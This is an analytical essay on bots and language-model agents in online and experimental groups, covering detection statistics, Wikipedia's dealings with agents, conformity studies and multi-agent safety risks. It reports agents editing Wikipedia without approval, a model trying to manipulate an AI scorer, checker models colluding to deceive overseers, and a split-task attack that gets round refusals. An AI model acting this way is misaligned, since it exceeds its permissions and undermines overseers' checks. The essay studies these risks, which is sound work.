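Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that people are "ultimately responsible" for the spread of false news. They cite research in which bots linked equally to true and false stories while people preferred the false ones.

This conclusion goes further than the finding. Suppose that without bots 100 people would share a true story and 300 would share a false one, and that bots double both numbers. People's preferences explain why the false story is three times as popular, but the bots led another 300 people to share it. Removing the bots would reduce the spread of false news without changing the proportion of shared news that is false.

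Both sides of this argument depend on telling bots from people. Researchers will attribute bots' behaviour to people if their detection tool misses the bots, and will mistake people's enthusiasm for automated influence if the tool labels keen human users as bots.

### How many of the bots were people?

Critics of social bot research argue that detection tools mislabel too many people as bots. Bots are hard to distinguish from hacked or partly automated accounts, and because most accounts belong to people, even a small error rate can mislabel many of them.

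Let b be the true share of bots, t the share of bots that a tool correctly flags, and f the share of people that it wrongly flags. The share of all accounts that it flags is

m = tb + f(1 − b).

If 10 of 1,000 accounts were bots, a tool that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people would flag 9 bots and 99 people. Anyone who took this result at face value would report a bot share of 10.8%, which is within the range estimated for Twitter, although 92% of the flagged accounts would be people.

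These error rates are invented, so the example does not show that the published estimates are wrong. It shows that an estimate means little without its error rates. Researchers who know them can correct for them by solving for the true share:

b = (m − f) / (t − f).

If a tool flags 12% of accounts and catches 90% of bots, the estimated share of accounts that are bots depends on how often it wrongly flags people. After correcting for the tool's errors, the estimate is 11.4% if it wrongly flags 2% of people, but 2.5% if it wrongly flags 10%.

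The correction works for the total but does not identify the mislabelled accounts, which researchers need to know to study behaviour. A tool that treats frequent posting as a sign of automation will tend to flag the most active people as bots. The finding that bots post more than people would then be partly a result of how the tool defines a bot.

Researchers can avoid this problem by running bots themselves, because they know which accounts they control. The 2024 review mentions field experiments in which social bots gained influence by engaging with users. These experiments and the models support the claim that bots can influence people, including some they don't contact directly. Bots probably also amplified some political and low-credibility content on Twitter, though the amount is uncertain.

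The review also makes a larger claim, that bots significantly influenced elections and increased polarisation, and cites the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum. The evidence for this is much weaker. Nobody can observe the same campaign without bots, and bots may retweet angry posts because people are already angry. Strategically placed bots can win an election in the models, but this doesn't show that they have won a real one.

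### Reddit has both kinds

Reddit shares some features with Wikipedia and some with Twitter. It has norms for deploying bots, and many moderators openly use one called Automod, which applies rules that each community sets. But Tsvetkova and colleagues note that Reddit has no effective way to keep covert bots out. They report less political misinformation and conflict there than on Twitter, and attribute this to how Reddit works: users post within communities, moderators remove material, and other users vote posts up or down. This suggests that a community can limit the harm from covert bots without identifying them all, although Reddit and Twitter also differ in who uses them and why.

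Automod does not necessarily save moderators work. It takes over menial tasks, but moderators have to update its rules as users change their language and behaviour, and answer many people it has wrongly banned. Bots can also affect how people write, even when they are labelled as bots. Users who reply to automated entertainment accounts, such as one that posts haiku, tend to pick up the bots' words and emotional tone.

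### Accounts run by language models

Most of the bots in these studies followed simple rules, but in March 2026 Wikipedia's volunteers had to deal with TomWikiAssist, a language-model agent. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the company Covexent. The agent wrote articles on topics including Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Gizmodo reports that, according to posts on the agent's blog, it had been told to edit Wikipedia but had chosen the articles itself and made changes without human approval.

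After the account had published several articles, a volunteer noticed it and asked about it, and the agent immediately disclosed that it was an AI. Ilyas Lebleu, another volunteer, then blocked it for operating without approval. The existing bot rules were enough to justify the block, although they were written with much simpler programs in mind. On its blog, the agent accepted that the block was fair but complained about how editors had questioned it.

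Later that month editors adopted Lebleu's proposal for a stricter guideline on text from language models. The previous version had prohibited only generating whole new articles, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one allows editors to use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content. Lebleu told Reporters' Lab that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". If an agent produced one article an hour and a volunteer needed 30 minutes to check each, reviewing a day's output would take 12 hours.

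TomWikiAssist had a name that suggested automation and answered honestly when asked. According to a comment reported by ForkLog, editors were lucky, since other operators have reasons to hide their agents.

In a second case, nobody had declared the agents. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, describes these actions as unauthorised, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the edits were not on pages that general readers see. The foundation also reported that agents had tried and failed to abuse its hosted note-taking tool. It suspects that a surge of automated requests helped cause a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anybody had compromised its systems or data.

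The foundation found the edits by investigating its own sites after reports of OpenAI agents acting without permission elsewhere. Wikipedia's register shows which bots have approval, but not which of the remaining accounts are machines. A law requiring bots to identify themselves would also fail to reveal those whose operators ignored it. But Wikipedia keeps a public history of edits, so the foundation could publish a list of the ones it suspected and volunteers could inspect them.

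Language models make bots harder to detect on social platforms. An operator who once had to post the same sentence from a hundred accounts can now have a model write a different version for each and reply to whoever answers. Detection tools may therefore catch fewer bots while still mislabelling people. If a tool flags 12% of all accounts and wrongly flags 5% of people, the formula above gives a bot share of about 8% when the tool catches 90% of bots, and 28% when it catches only 30%. As the share of bots caught (t) approaches the share of people wrongly flagged (f), the tool loses its ability to distinguish bots from people. We can't tell how common such accounts are from known cases, because those include only accounts that disclosed themselves or got caught.

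Warnings about "AI swarms" concern many language-model accounts that appear to be independent people but work together for one operator. The argument is that language models can write varied, responsive posts cheaply, and it draws on older findings about groups, such as that a committed minority can change a convention. Both parts are plausible, but the models of bot influence rely on assumptions about how people respond. Neither case on Wikipedia tests the warning, since TomWikiAssist was a single agent that disclosed what it was, and the edits attributed to OpenAI's agents were made where general readers would not see them.

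A swarm would also have a weakness that a lone covert account does not. Its accounts have to promote the same opinion at about the same time to make it look popular, however varied their wording. A platform can look for that correlated behaviour without judging whether any single post came from a machine. But a genuine campaign by people can produce the same pattern, so a platform that acts on the pattern alone risks silencing those people.

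## Do the findings hold for agents built on language models?

Unlike most of the bots described so far, language-model agents can talk, adapt to new instructions and imitate people, and many run on the same model. Each of these differences puts some earlier findings in doubt.

The bots in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment could only cooperate or defect, so the ten-point drop in cooperation when people were told they were playing a bot may not apply to an agent that can make promises or explain its choices. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Conversation might reduce that imbalance, or make it worse if people decide that a machine's promises mean little.

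The finding that machines adapt more slowly than people is also in doubt. The bots that copied human play in the group formation game were pursuing the goal of an earlier game, and an agent that can read the new rules might avoid that mistake. The idea that machines help by offsetting human weaknesses may not hold for language models, because they learn from human writing. If they have picked up people's habit of following the majority, they will add to that weakness. Agents that share a language model undermine the assumption, common in evolutionary models, that machine agents act independently.

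Researchers have tested agents built on language models mainly in groups without people. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) note in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that most network research covers either people alone or machines alone. Results from machine-only groups are hypotheses about mixed groups until someone replicates them with people taking part.

### How agents settle on a convention

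Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, asked whether language-model agents could arrive at a shared convention that nobody had proposed. They used the naming game, which works as follows:

1. The experimenters pick two agents at random from a population of 24.
2. Each agent sees the same ten letters in random order, together with a record of its last five games: what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it earned.
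3. Each agent picks a letter. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50.
4. Both agents add the result to their records, and the experimenters pick another pair.

The agents were not told that they belonged to a larger population, and they were rewarded only for matching their current partner. Every population still came to use a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened by the fifteenth round of play across the population. Groups of 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds.

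Some letters won more often than others, so Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, to find out why. With an empty record, an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third game, it chose M 56.3% of the time on average across the eight likely histories.

The preference came from how the agent responded to mismatches. After one mismatch, it nearly always switched to its partner's letter. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. This difference made M slightly more common, so agents matched on M more often and kept using it.

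Ashery and colleagues traced this bias by giving a single agent different histories, so it lies in how one agent responds to others, much like a threshold in Granovetter's riot. A test of one agent would detect it if the agent were given several invented histories instead of an empty one. Hemmatian and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the bias as existing only at the level of the group. They also go too far in saying it has no human counterpart, because Ashery and colleagues say only that the effect appears specific to language models and that researchers should look for it in humans.

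The experimenters also tried to overturn an established convention by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The share needed in experiments with people, or with one model, is therefore a poor guide to the share needed with another model.

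Critics objected that a model may know such games from its training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a word that has just succeeded. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the memory rule is standard in this kind of experiment and that the critics overlooked the collective bias and the tipping points. Training data could well explain why the agents coordinate at all, but it less easily explains why M should beat Q. For operators, the origin of the behaviour matters mainly because agents might coordinate less well on conventions that were not in their training data.

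Each of these populations consisted of copies of one model. Ashery and colleagues name mixed groups of people and agents as a next step, so their results don't show how many committed agents it would take to change a convention that people also use.

### When conformity overrides a preference

Agents in the naming game had a reason to agree, but those in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) did not. The study gave each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose which opinion to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own previous answer. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

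For almost all models and pairs, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose a given opinion:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the share of agents who hold the opinion minus the share who oppose it, so it runs from −1 to 1. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The number h measures the model's own leaning towards the opinion, and β measures how strongly the agent responds to that leaning and the majority combined.

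When β is greater than 1, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against. This happens if h is smaller than

h꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks the favoured opinion about 60% of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided moves towards it. But if fewer than about 40% of the agents hold the favoured opinion at the start, the group tends to move away from it and settles with about 97% holding the other opinion. The group is sure to recover from any start only if h is above the critical value h꜀, which is 0.27 when β is 2. Agents must then pick the favoured opinion at least 74% of the time when they see an even split. If β is 3, they must pick it 93% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models conform more, which would make a given leaning less likely to bring the group back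 to the favoured opinion.

When the agents ran on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck. The share was about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Some leanings were strong enough to withstand any majority. For example, Gemma agents always returned to favoring renewable energy, even when nearly all of them started out favoring fossil fuels.

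This helps reconcile the study with research that Hemmatian and colleagues cite, in which networks of language-model agents tended to converge on accurate answers. A strong pull towards the correct answer acts like a large h, while agents with a weak pull, or none, follow the existing majority.

The experimenters also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, 35 stubborn agents reversed the opinion of the 50 others, and the reversal lasted after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues say that fewer than 10% can be enough in some cases, but the 35 in their example made up 41% of the enlarged group.

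In the paper's title, "misalignment" means that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. This opinion is not necessarily harmful or contrary to human values; one of the pairs, for example, was cats and dogs. The set-up may also have encouraged conformity, because the prompt contained little except other agents' opinions, and the experimenters had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning.

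The prompt also identified the opinions as coming from other AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would follow a majority of people, or whether people would follow them. It does suggest that an attacker could sway a single agent without a real population, by showing it a forged list of opinions that gives the impression of a majority.

### Economic games without people

Language models have also played the games that earlier researchers used to study cooperation between people and bots. Every player in the following studies was a model, so the results provide no direct evidence about the machine penalty.

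Reasoning seems to make language models less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared language models with earlier human players in a public goods game where groups could punish free riders, and found that models trained to reason became free riders. If reasoning does have this effect, experiments that switch it off may make agents look more cooperative than the ones people will meet.

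A second difficulty is that agents can cooperate for reasons that have little to do with their partners. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six agents played a collective-risk game, the kind that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used to study delegation. The experimenters varied the risk p of losing the money from 0 to 100% and calculated the best possible play against scripted partners. Suppose each player's fair share is half their money, and the group will miss its target if one player doesn't pay. Paying leaves that player half for certain, while not paying leaves everything with probability 1 − p, so a selfish player should pay only if p is above 50%. An agent that pays its fair share whatever the risk would therefore seem to choose well at 90% and waste money at 10%. The experimenters also put two different models in the same group, in every split from one to five players,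 and the same design would work with people.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used a cooperation dilemma on a network and falsely told the agents that their neighbours were human. Agents could match the overall level of cooperation in a human group without responding to their neighbours as people do. Such agents would be good enough for a simulation that needs only the average, but they could fail in a mixed group, where people react to how an agent responds to a particular act of cooperation or defection.

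### What happened on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026 and offered researchers a much larger population than any laboratory. Its homepage claimed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), the site reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments by 29 March. But that study's 61 days of data contained only 175,036 distinct agents, so most registered accounts had apparently written little or nothing.

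Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's population consisted only of agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society of agents with no human users involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key (the password a program uses to reach the site) could post on behalf of an agent. It also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who investigated screenshots that had contributed to headlines about conscious AI. He found that several of the most popular were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

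A person may have heavily shaped even a post that a model wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and concludes that the agents resemble programmable personas more than independent actors. Some owners give detailed orders, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. People also bypassed the site's verification to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents.

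Moltbook may therefore mix people and agents in unknown proportions. People posted covertly among its bots, the reverse of the problem on Twitter. Researchers can't subtract the human contribution without a detector with known error rates, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* states that its data do not distinguish autonomous agents from ones that people direct or operate.

Some findings depend less on whether people or agents wrote the posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kind of content that earned upvotes. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a study that found little reciprocity and shallow exchanges. If people wrote some of the posts, these patterns are harder to attribute to the agents but still describe the site. Claims that agents spontaneously founded a culture there need much better evidence about who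 wrote what.

### Experiments with people and language models together

Three experiments placed people and language-model agents in the same group. Raja Marjieh and Nori Jacoby worked on all three, so the teams were not independent.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) examines how stories change as they pass through a network. Each position in a five-by-five grid began with the same short story about John, who cannot find his key until he hears his cat playing with it. Each position went through 25 steps, and at each one a person or a GPT-4o agent picked a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. The experimenters compared a human-only network, an agent-only network and a mixed one. Other people rated the stories without knowing who had written them.

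People kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories, while the agents dropped them and drifted towards words such as "cosmic" and "celestial". The agents' stories were the most varied at first, but their diversity, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 over the experiment. Diversity in the mixed network rose by 0.098 and ended the highest of the three. Hemmatian and colleagues attribute this to people injecting novelty and the AI preserving continuity, which reverses the roles they played.

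Raters gave the mixed network's stories the lowest average rating of any condition, slightly below that of stories by people alone. The comparison is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The human-only condition had 625 participants, exactly enough to fill one grid 25 times, so each condition amounts to a single network. Although Shiiku and colleagues describe the mixed network as half human, their totals of 254 people and 371 remaining model calls imply that people wrote about 41% of its stories.

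Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, ran many more groups. Players tried to guess a hidden word, and after each guess they learned how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. Each player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player in a chain of ten. Every condition had 200 chains. In the mixed chains, people played 1,058 turns and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents played 1,018. The experimenters did not tell people that some guesses might come from an AI.

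The mixed chains scored highest overall, but human-only chains had caught up by the last two rounds, so mixing mainly helped chains reach high scores sooner. Agents benefited much more than people did. They scored 0.62 standard deviations higher in mixed chains than in agent-only chains, while people did about as well in mixed chains as in human-only ones.

The agents' weakness was that they stayed close to the previous best guess. A language model that classified the guesses put 99% of the turns in agent-only chains in this category, whether the previous guess had been good or bad. People adapted more in this task, searching more widely when the hint was poor. Making the agents' answers more random did not improve their scores, whereas random moves helped people colour a network. The agents needed guesses from a different part of the vocabulary, but the added randomness only varied their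 choice among guesses they already tended to make.

Adding a second model helped, but only about a third as much as adding people. Chains of Gemini agents alone averaged 65.3, compared with 72.8 for chains of Gemini and GPT-5.1 agents and 87.8 for chains of people and Gemini agents.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) applied the grid to opinions. The grid began with a nearly even split of statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Over eight rounds, participants chose the neighbouring statement they thought the group would most likely accept, then rewrote it. The mixed grid was half people and half Grok agents.

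The experimenters scored each statement as 1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and measured polarisation as the variance of the scores. Polarisation started near 1 and fell in all three conditions. The mixed grid ended lowest, at 0.20, but its opposing statements had disappeared. A grid with 18 supporting statements, 7 neutral ones and none against would have a variance of 0.20. Low polarisation can therefore mean that people found common ground or that one side's statements disappeared.

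The result is also only a first trial of a method, as Gaubert and colleagues stress. They ran the human-only and mixed grids once each and the agent-only grid 21 times. The confidence interval around the agent-only average implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3. The human-only and mixed results both lie within one standard deviation of that average, so chance could explain the whole difference. Polarisation in the agent-only grid also depended on the instructions, ending at 0.57 when agents gave their own opinion and 0.36 when they predicted the group's.

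### Does adding more AI help?

Hemmatian and colleagues propose that a few well-placed AI agents help a group, but that performance falls when people become the minority, a pattern they call an inverted U. They base the rise on experiments such as the one with noisy colouring bots, and the fall on research on human-AI teams in which people in the minority lost trust and shared understanding. These studies used different tasks and different machines, and none traced the whole curve. Hemmatian and colleagues list the curve among the predictions to test.

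The three mixed experiments offer a rough check, since each compared groups with no agents, about half agents and only agents.

| Outcome | People only | Mixed | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated creativity of stories, from 1 to 5 | 2.48 | 2.33 | 3.57 |
| Average diversity of stories, from 0 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word-guessing score | Between the other two | 87.8 | 65.3 |
| Final polarisation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

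Only the word-guessing scores follow an inverted U, and loss of trust can't be the reason, because people didn't know that agents were taking part. Rated creativity dips in the middle, and average diversity rises steadily with the share of agents. The best mixture evidently depends on the task and on what the group wants. With only three points on each curve, we can't tell whether 10% or 60% would have been better than 50%.

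Han and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the share of AI, its transparency and the coordination between agents. Such experiments would also help show how people respond to knowing that a machine wrote something. The word-guessing and opinion experiments could not test this because they hid which contributions came from machines, so they measured only how people respond to what language models write.

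### How many independent agents are there?

A group can average out its members' mistakes only if the mistakes differ. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two agents. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. This is the effective number of independent agents. It follows from the same arithmetic that made correlated trading programs produce large imbalances between buying and selling.

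| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of r = 0.3, a hundred agents are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and adding 900 more makes almost no difference because the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

Agents' choices can be correlated because they share a model or because they influence each other. The naming game shows each cause separately. When copies of one model could choose only Q or M, they chose almost at random at first and agreed completely only after playing together. When they could choose any letter of the alphabet, nearly all of them picked A before any interaction. Using several models could reduce the agreement that comes from sharing a model, but might do little about the agreement that comes from interaction.

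Evidence of homogenised output suggests that r may be well above zero. In the word-guessing experiment, only 37% of the guesses in an agent-only chain were distinct, compared with 58% in a mixed chain and 86% when one person made all the guesses. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 improved the score, but the share of distinct guesses stayed at 37%. Li and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI assistance improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more alike. Hemmatian and colleagues add that operators can clone agents, so near-duplicates can fill a network.

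None of these figures measures r. Two agents may use the same words and make different mistakes, or make the same mistake in different words. The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and the correlation between deployed agents will vary with the task, the models and each agent's private information.

The formula predicts that adding agents can make a group's average less accurate. Suppose 50 people make independent errors, and 50 agents join them whose errors are just as large but have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and none with the people's. If every estimate counts equally, the effective number falls from 50 to 12, so the group would do better to ignore the agents. Even if each agent's typical error were half as large as a person's, the combined average would be only as accurate as that of about 41 people. The agents' estimates still contain information. In the original case, a group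 that gave the agents' average the weight of about three people would reach an effective number of 53.

Real people's errors are also correlated, which would narrow the gap. But people who see the agents' answers first may copy them, and that would widen it. An experimenter could test the prediction by asking mixed groups questions with known answers, measuring r, and comparing equal votes with votes weighted according to r. The experimenter would need to measure r again whenever the agents' underlying model changed.

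## Can individually safe agents make up an unsafe society?

The two bookselling programs on Amazon each looked sensible against a fixed competitor, and together they priced a biology book at over $23 million. Some AI safety researchers expect the same pattern from far more capable agents, with worse consequences than an absurd price. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* puts the concern in a sentence: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The argument behind it has three steps:

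1. Most safety tests examine one AI system with one user.
2. What a population does depends on how its members respond to one another.
3. Passing those tests therefore does not show that a population is safe.

Tests of a population's members are not enough evidence to call the population safe. That is not grounds for calling it dangerous, because the interactions that the tests leave out may turn out to be harmless or even helpful, as when Wikipedia's other tools and volunteers repaired vandalism during ClueBot NG's outage.

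### Do safety tests still examine one system at a time?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a report by 44 researchers, including Rahwan, for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They wrote that developers build and test AI systems in isolation and that, to their knowledge, security tests of the leading models covered only individual systems. Such tests usually assume a malicious human user, not another agent.

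A small experiment in the same report shows that a safety test can miss manipulation if the model deals only with people. The experimenters trained a language model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how planted instructions can manipulate other language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another language model to do the scoring, and never when it expected a person. The training had supplied the idea, and the model was small and is now old, so the 4% is a poor guide to current systems.

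Hammond and colleagues were describing early 2025, and testing may have changed since. Official bodies have taken up the subject. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more space than the first edition did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that failures by agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks. That finding supports the second step of the argument but doesn't show how large the added risks are.

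Methods for testing groups are less settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes practices for multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research. Its digital edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), lists "Multi-Agent Stability" under testing and deployment, as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) announced new research from Gradient Institute, which the Australian AI Safety Institute released in August 2026. Gradient's earlier report assumed that one organisation controls every agent. The new one covers agents that deal with the agents of partners, suppliers and customers, which is closer to a mixed population. Evaluators can use its framework of risks and controls to decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

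Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. To answer the argument, they would have to report how groups containing the model behave, which other agents and people were in those groups, and how the model behaves alone under the same conditions. Testing several copies of one model together would be a start, but would leave out people and other companies' agents. Hammond and colleagues note that developers whose agents will interact may need to test them together, but that commercial secrecy discourages this.

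### What a low failure rate does not reveal

Even a perfectly accurate test of one agent leaves many questions about a society of agents unanswered. Suppose 1,000 agents are at work, and tests have correctly shown that each makes a serious error on one day in 1,000.

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent makes a serious error on a given day is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a single error is a disaster, this population is unsafe even though each agent is very reliable. If a disaster requires at least ten agents to err on the same day, the chance is only about one in nine million. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model and the same unusual input makes them all err, they fail together on one day in 1,000. Testing the agents individually gives the same result in each case.

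So far the agents have not responded to each other. When they do, the measured rate may no longer apply, because one agent's error can become another's input. Conventions can also clash even if no agent makes an error. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a rule that is safe on its own. The failures are unsurprising, since the copies were trained to disagree, and they don't show how often real vehicles would clash.

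### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among several agents by what the agents want and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, such as the drivers in the simulation, who all wanted to let the ambulance through. It is most likely when agents have no time to communicate or have never met.

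**Conflict** is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. It covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another, including wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. In the GovSim simulations, agents running on 15 language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. The most successful model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and no people took part.

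**Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want, such as two pricing programs keeping prices high at their customers' expense. It can also defeat safety measures. Some developers have one AI system check another's work, which is useful only if the two don't cooperate to deceive the people relying on the check.

Conflict shows most clearly why aligning each agent with its user may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose 100 people want to eat out, the town has 150 free tables, and each person's assistant tries to book three. The first 50 assistants take every table. Until they release the extra 100, the other 50 people can't get a table, even though there are enough for everyone. Each assistant does what its user wants, so a test with one user would not reveal the problem.

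One reply is that a well-aligned assistant would have considered the other diners. Whether this defends the individual approach depends on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues use the word in a thin sense, for a system that follows the values and preferences of the person or organisation it acts for. Others use a thicker sense, in which the system must also do good. An assistant aligned in the thick sense might hold only one table. The drivers would still have blocked the ambulance even if they were aligned in that sense, because an agent can mean well without knowing which side of the road the other will choose.

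The report also lists seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure. Apart from the 2010 flash crash, the examples in the table are invented.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information makes deception and failed bargains possible | A seller's agent conceals a fault from a buyer |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections changes the whole group | Agents repeat one agent's mistake until people take it as confirmed |
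| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour | Customers switch to whichever assistant bargains most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops | The flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | Two firms' agents abandon a good deal because neither can verify the other's promise |
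| Emergent agency | A combination of agents has goals or abilities that no member has | Several narrow agents carry out a project that none could manage alone |
| Multi-agent security | Interactions create new ways to attack and be attacked | One agent passes a planted instruction to the next |

The taxonomy lists ways things could go wrong without estimating how likely each is. Hammond and colleagues say that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They also say that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of having many agents. Their evidence comes mostly from groups of machines, in which people appear as owners, attackers or victims.

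Jones and colleagues (2024) tested whether a human attacker could get harmful work done by dividing it between two models. One was highly capable but refused harmful requests. The other was less capable and had its safeguards removed. On a task that involved writing vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. The attacker gave the capable model only the parts it wouldn't refuse and the weaker model only the parts it could do. The experiment shows that models that appear safe when tested separately can be unsafe in combination, although it doesn't show this for two well-behaved models, since one had no safeguards.

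### Could general intelligence arise from many narrow agents?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the idea of new group abilities much further in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. The researchers argue that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and they call this "patchwork AGI". If they are right, developers who watch only for a single model to reach that level may miss AGI when it appears.

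In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results. One argument for expecting more of this is that customers have little reason to pay for the most powerful model if a cheaper specialist is good enough. Shared communication standards also make specialists easier to find and combine.

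A network that has every skill a job needs can still fail at the job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and for each step the network has a specialist that gets it right 95% of the time. If nothing checks the work, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If a new coordinating agent catches and corrects four out of five errors, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 82%. The specialists haven't changed, so repeating their individual tests would not reveal the improvement. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a better coordinator could produce such a jump, though abilities could also build up slowly, or without any coordinator if agents buy skills from one another.

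There might therefore be no moment when patchwork AGI clearly arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking, across a wide range of subjects, the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete but no single member can. They also suggest watching for stable, closely connected clusters of agents.

The patchwork may include people. An agent network could hire somebody to inspect a building or give an expert opinion, while the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call this patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. They require that the agents make the decisions because people with good tools can already do anything people routinely do, so a group directed by a human would meet the definition trivially. A company in which a manager assigns tasks to 50 agents and a network in which agents assign tasks to 50 people could have the same mix of people and agents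 but very different risks.

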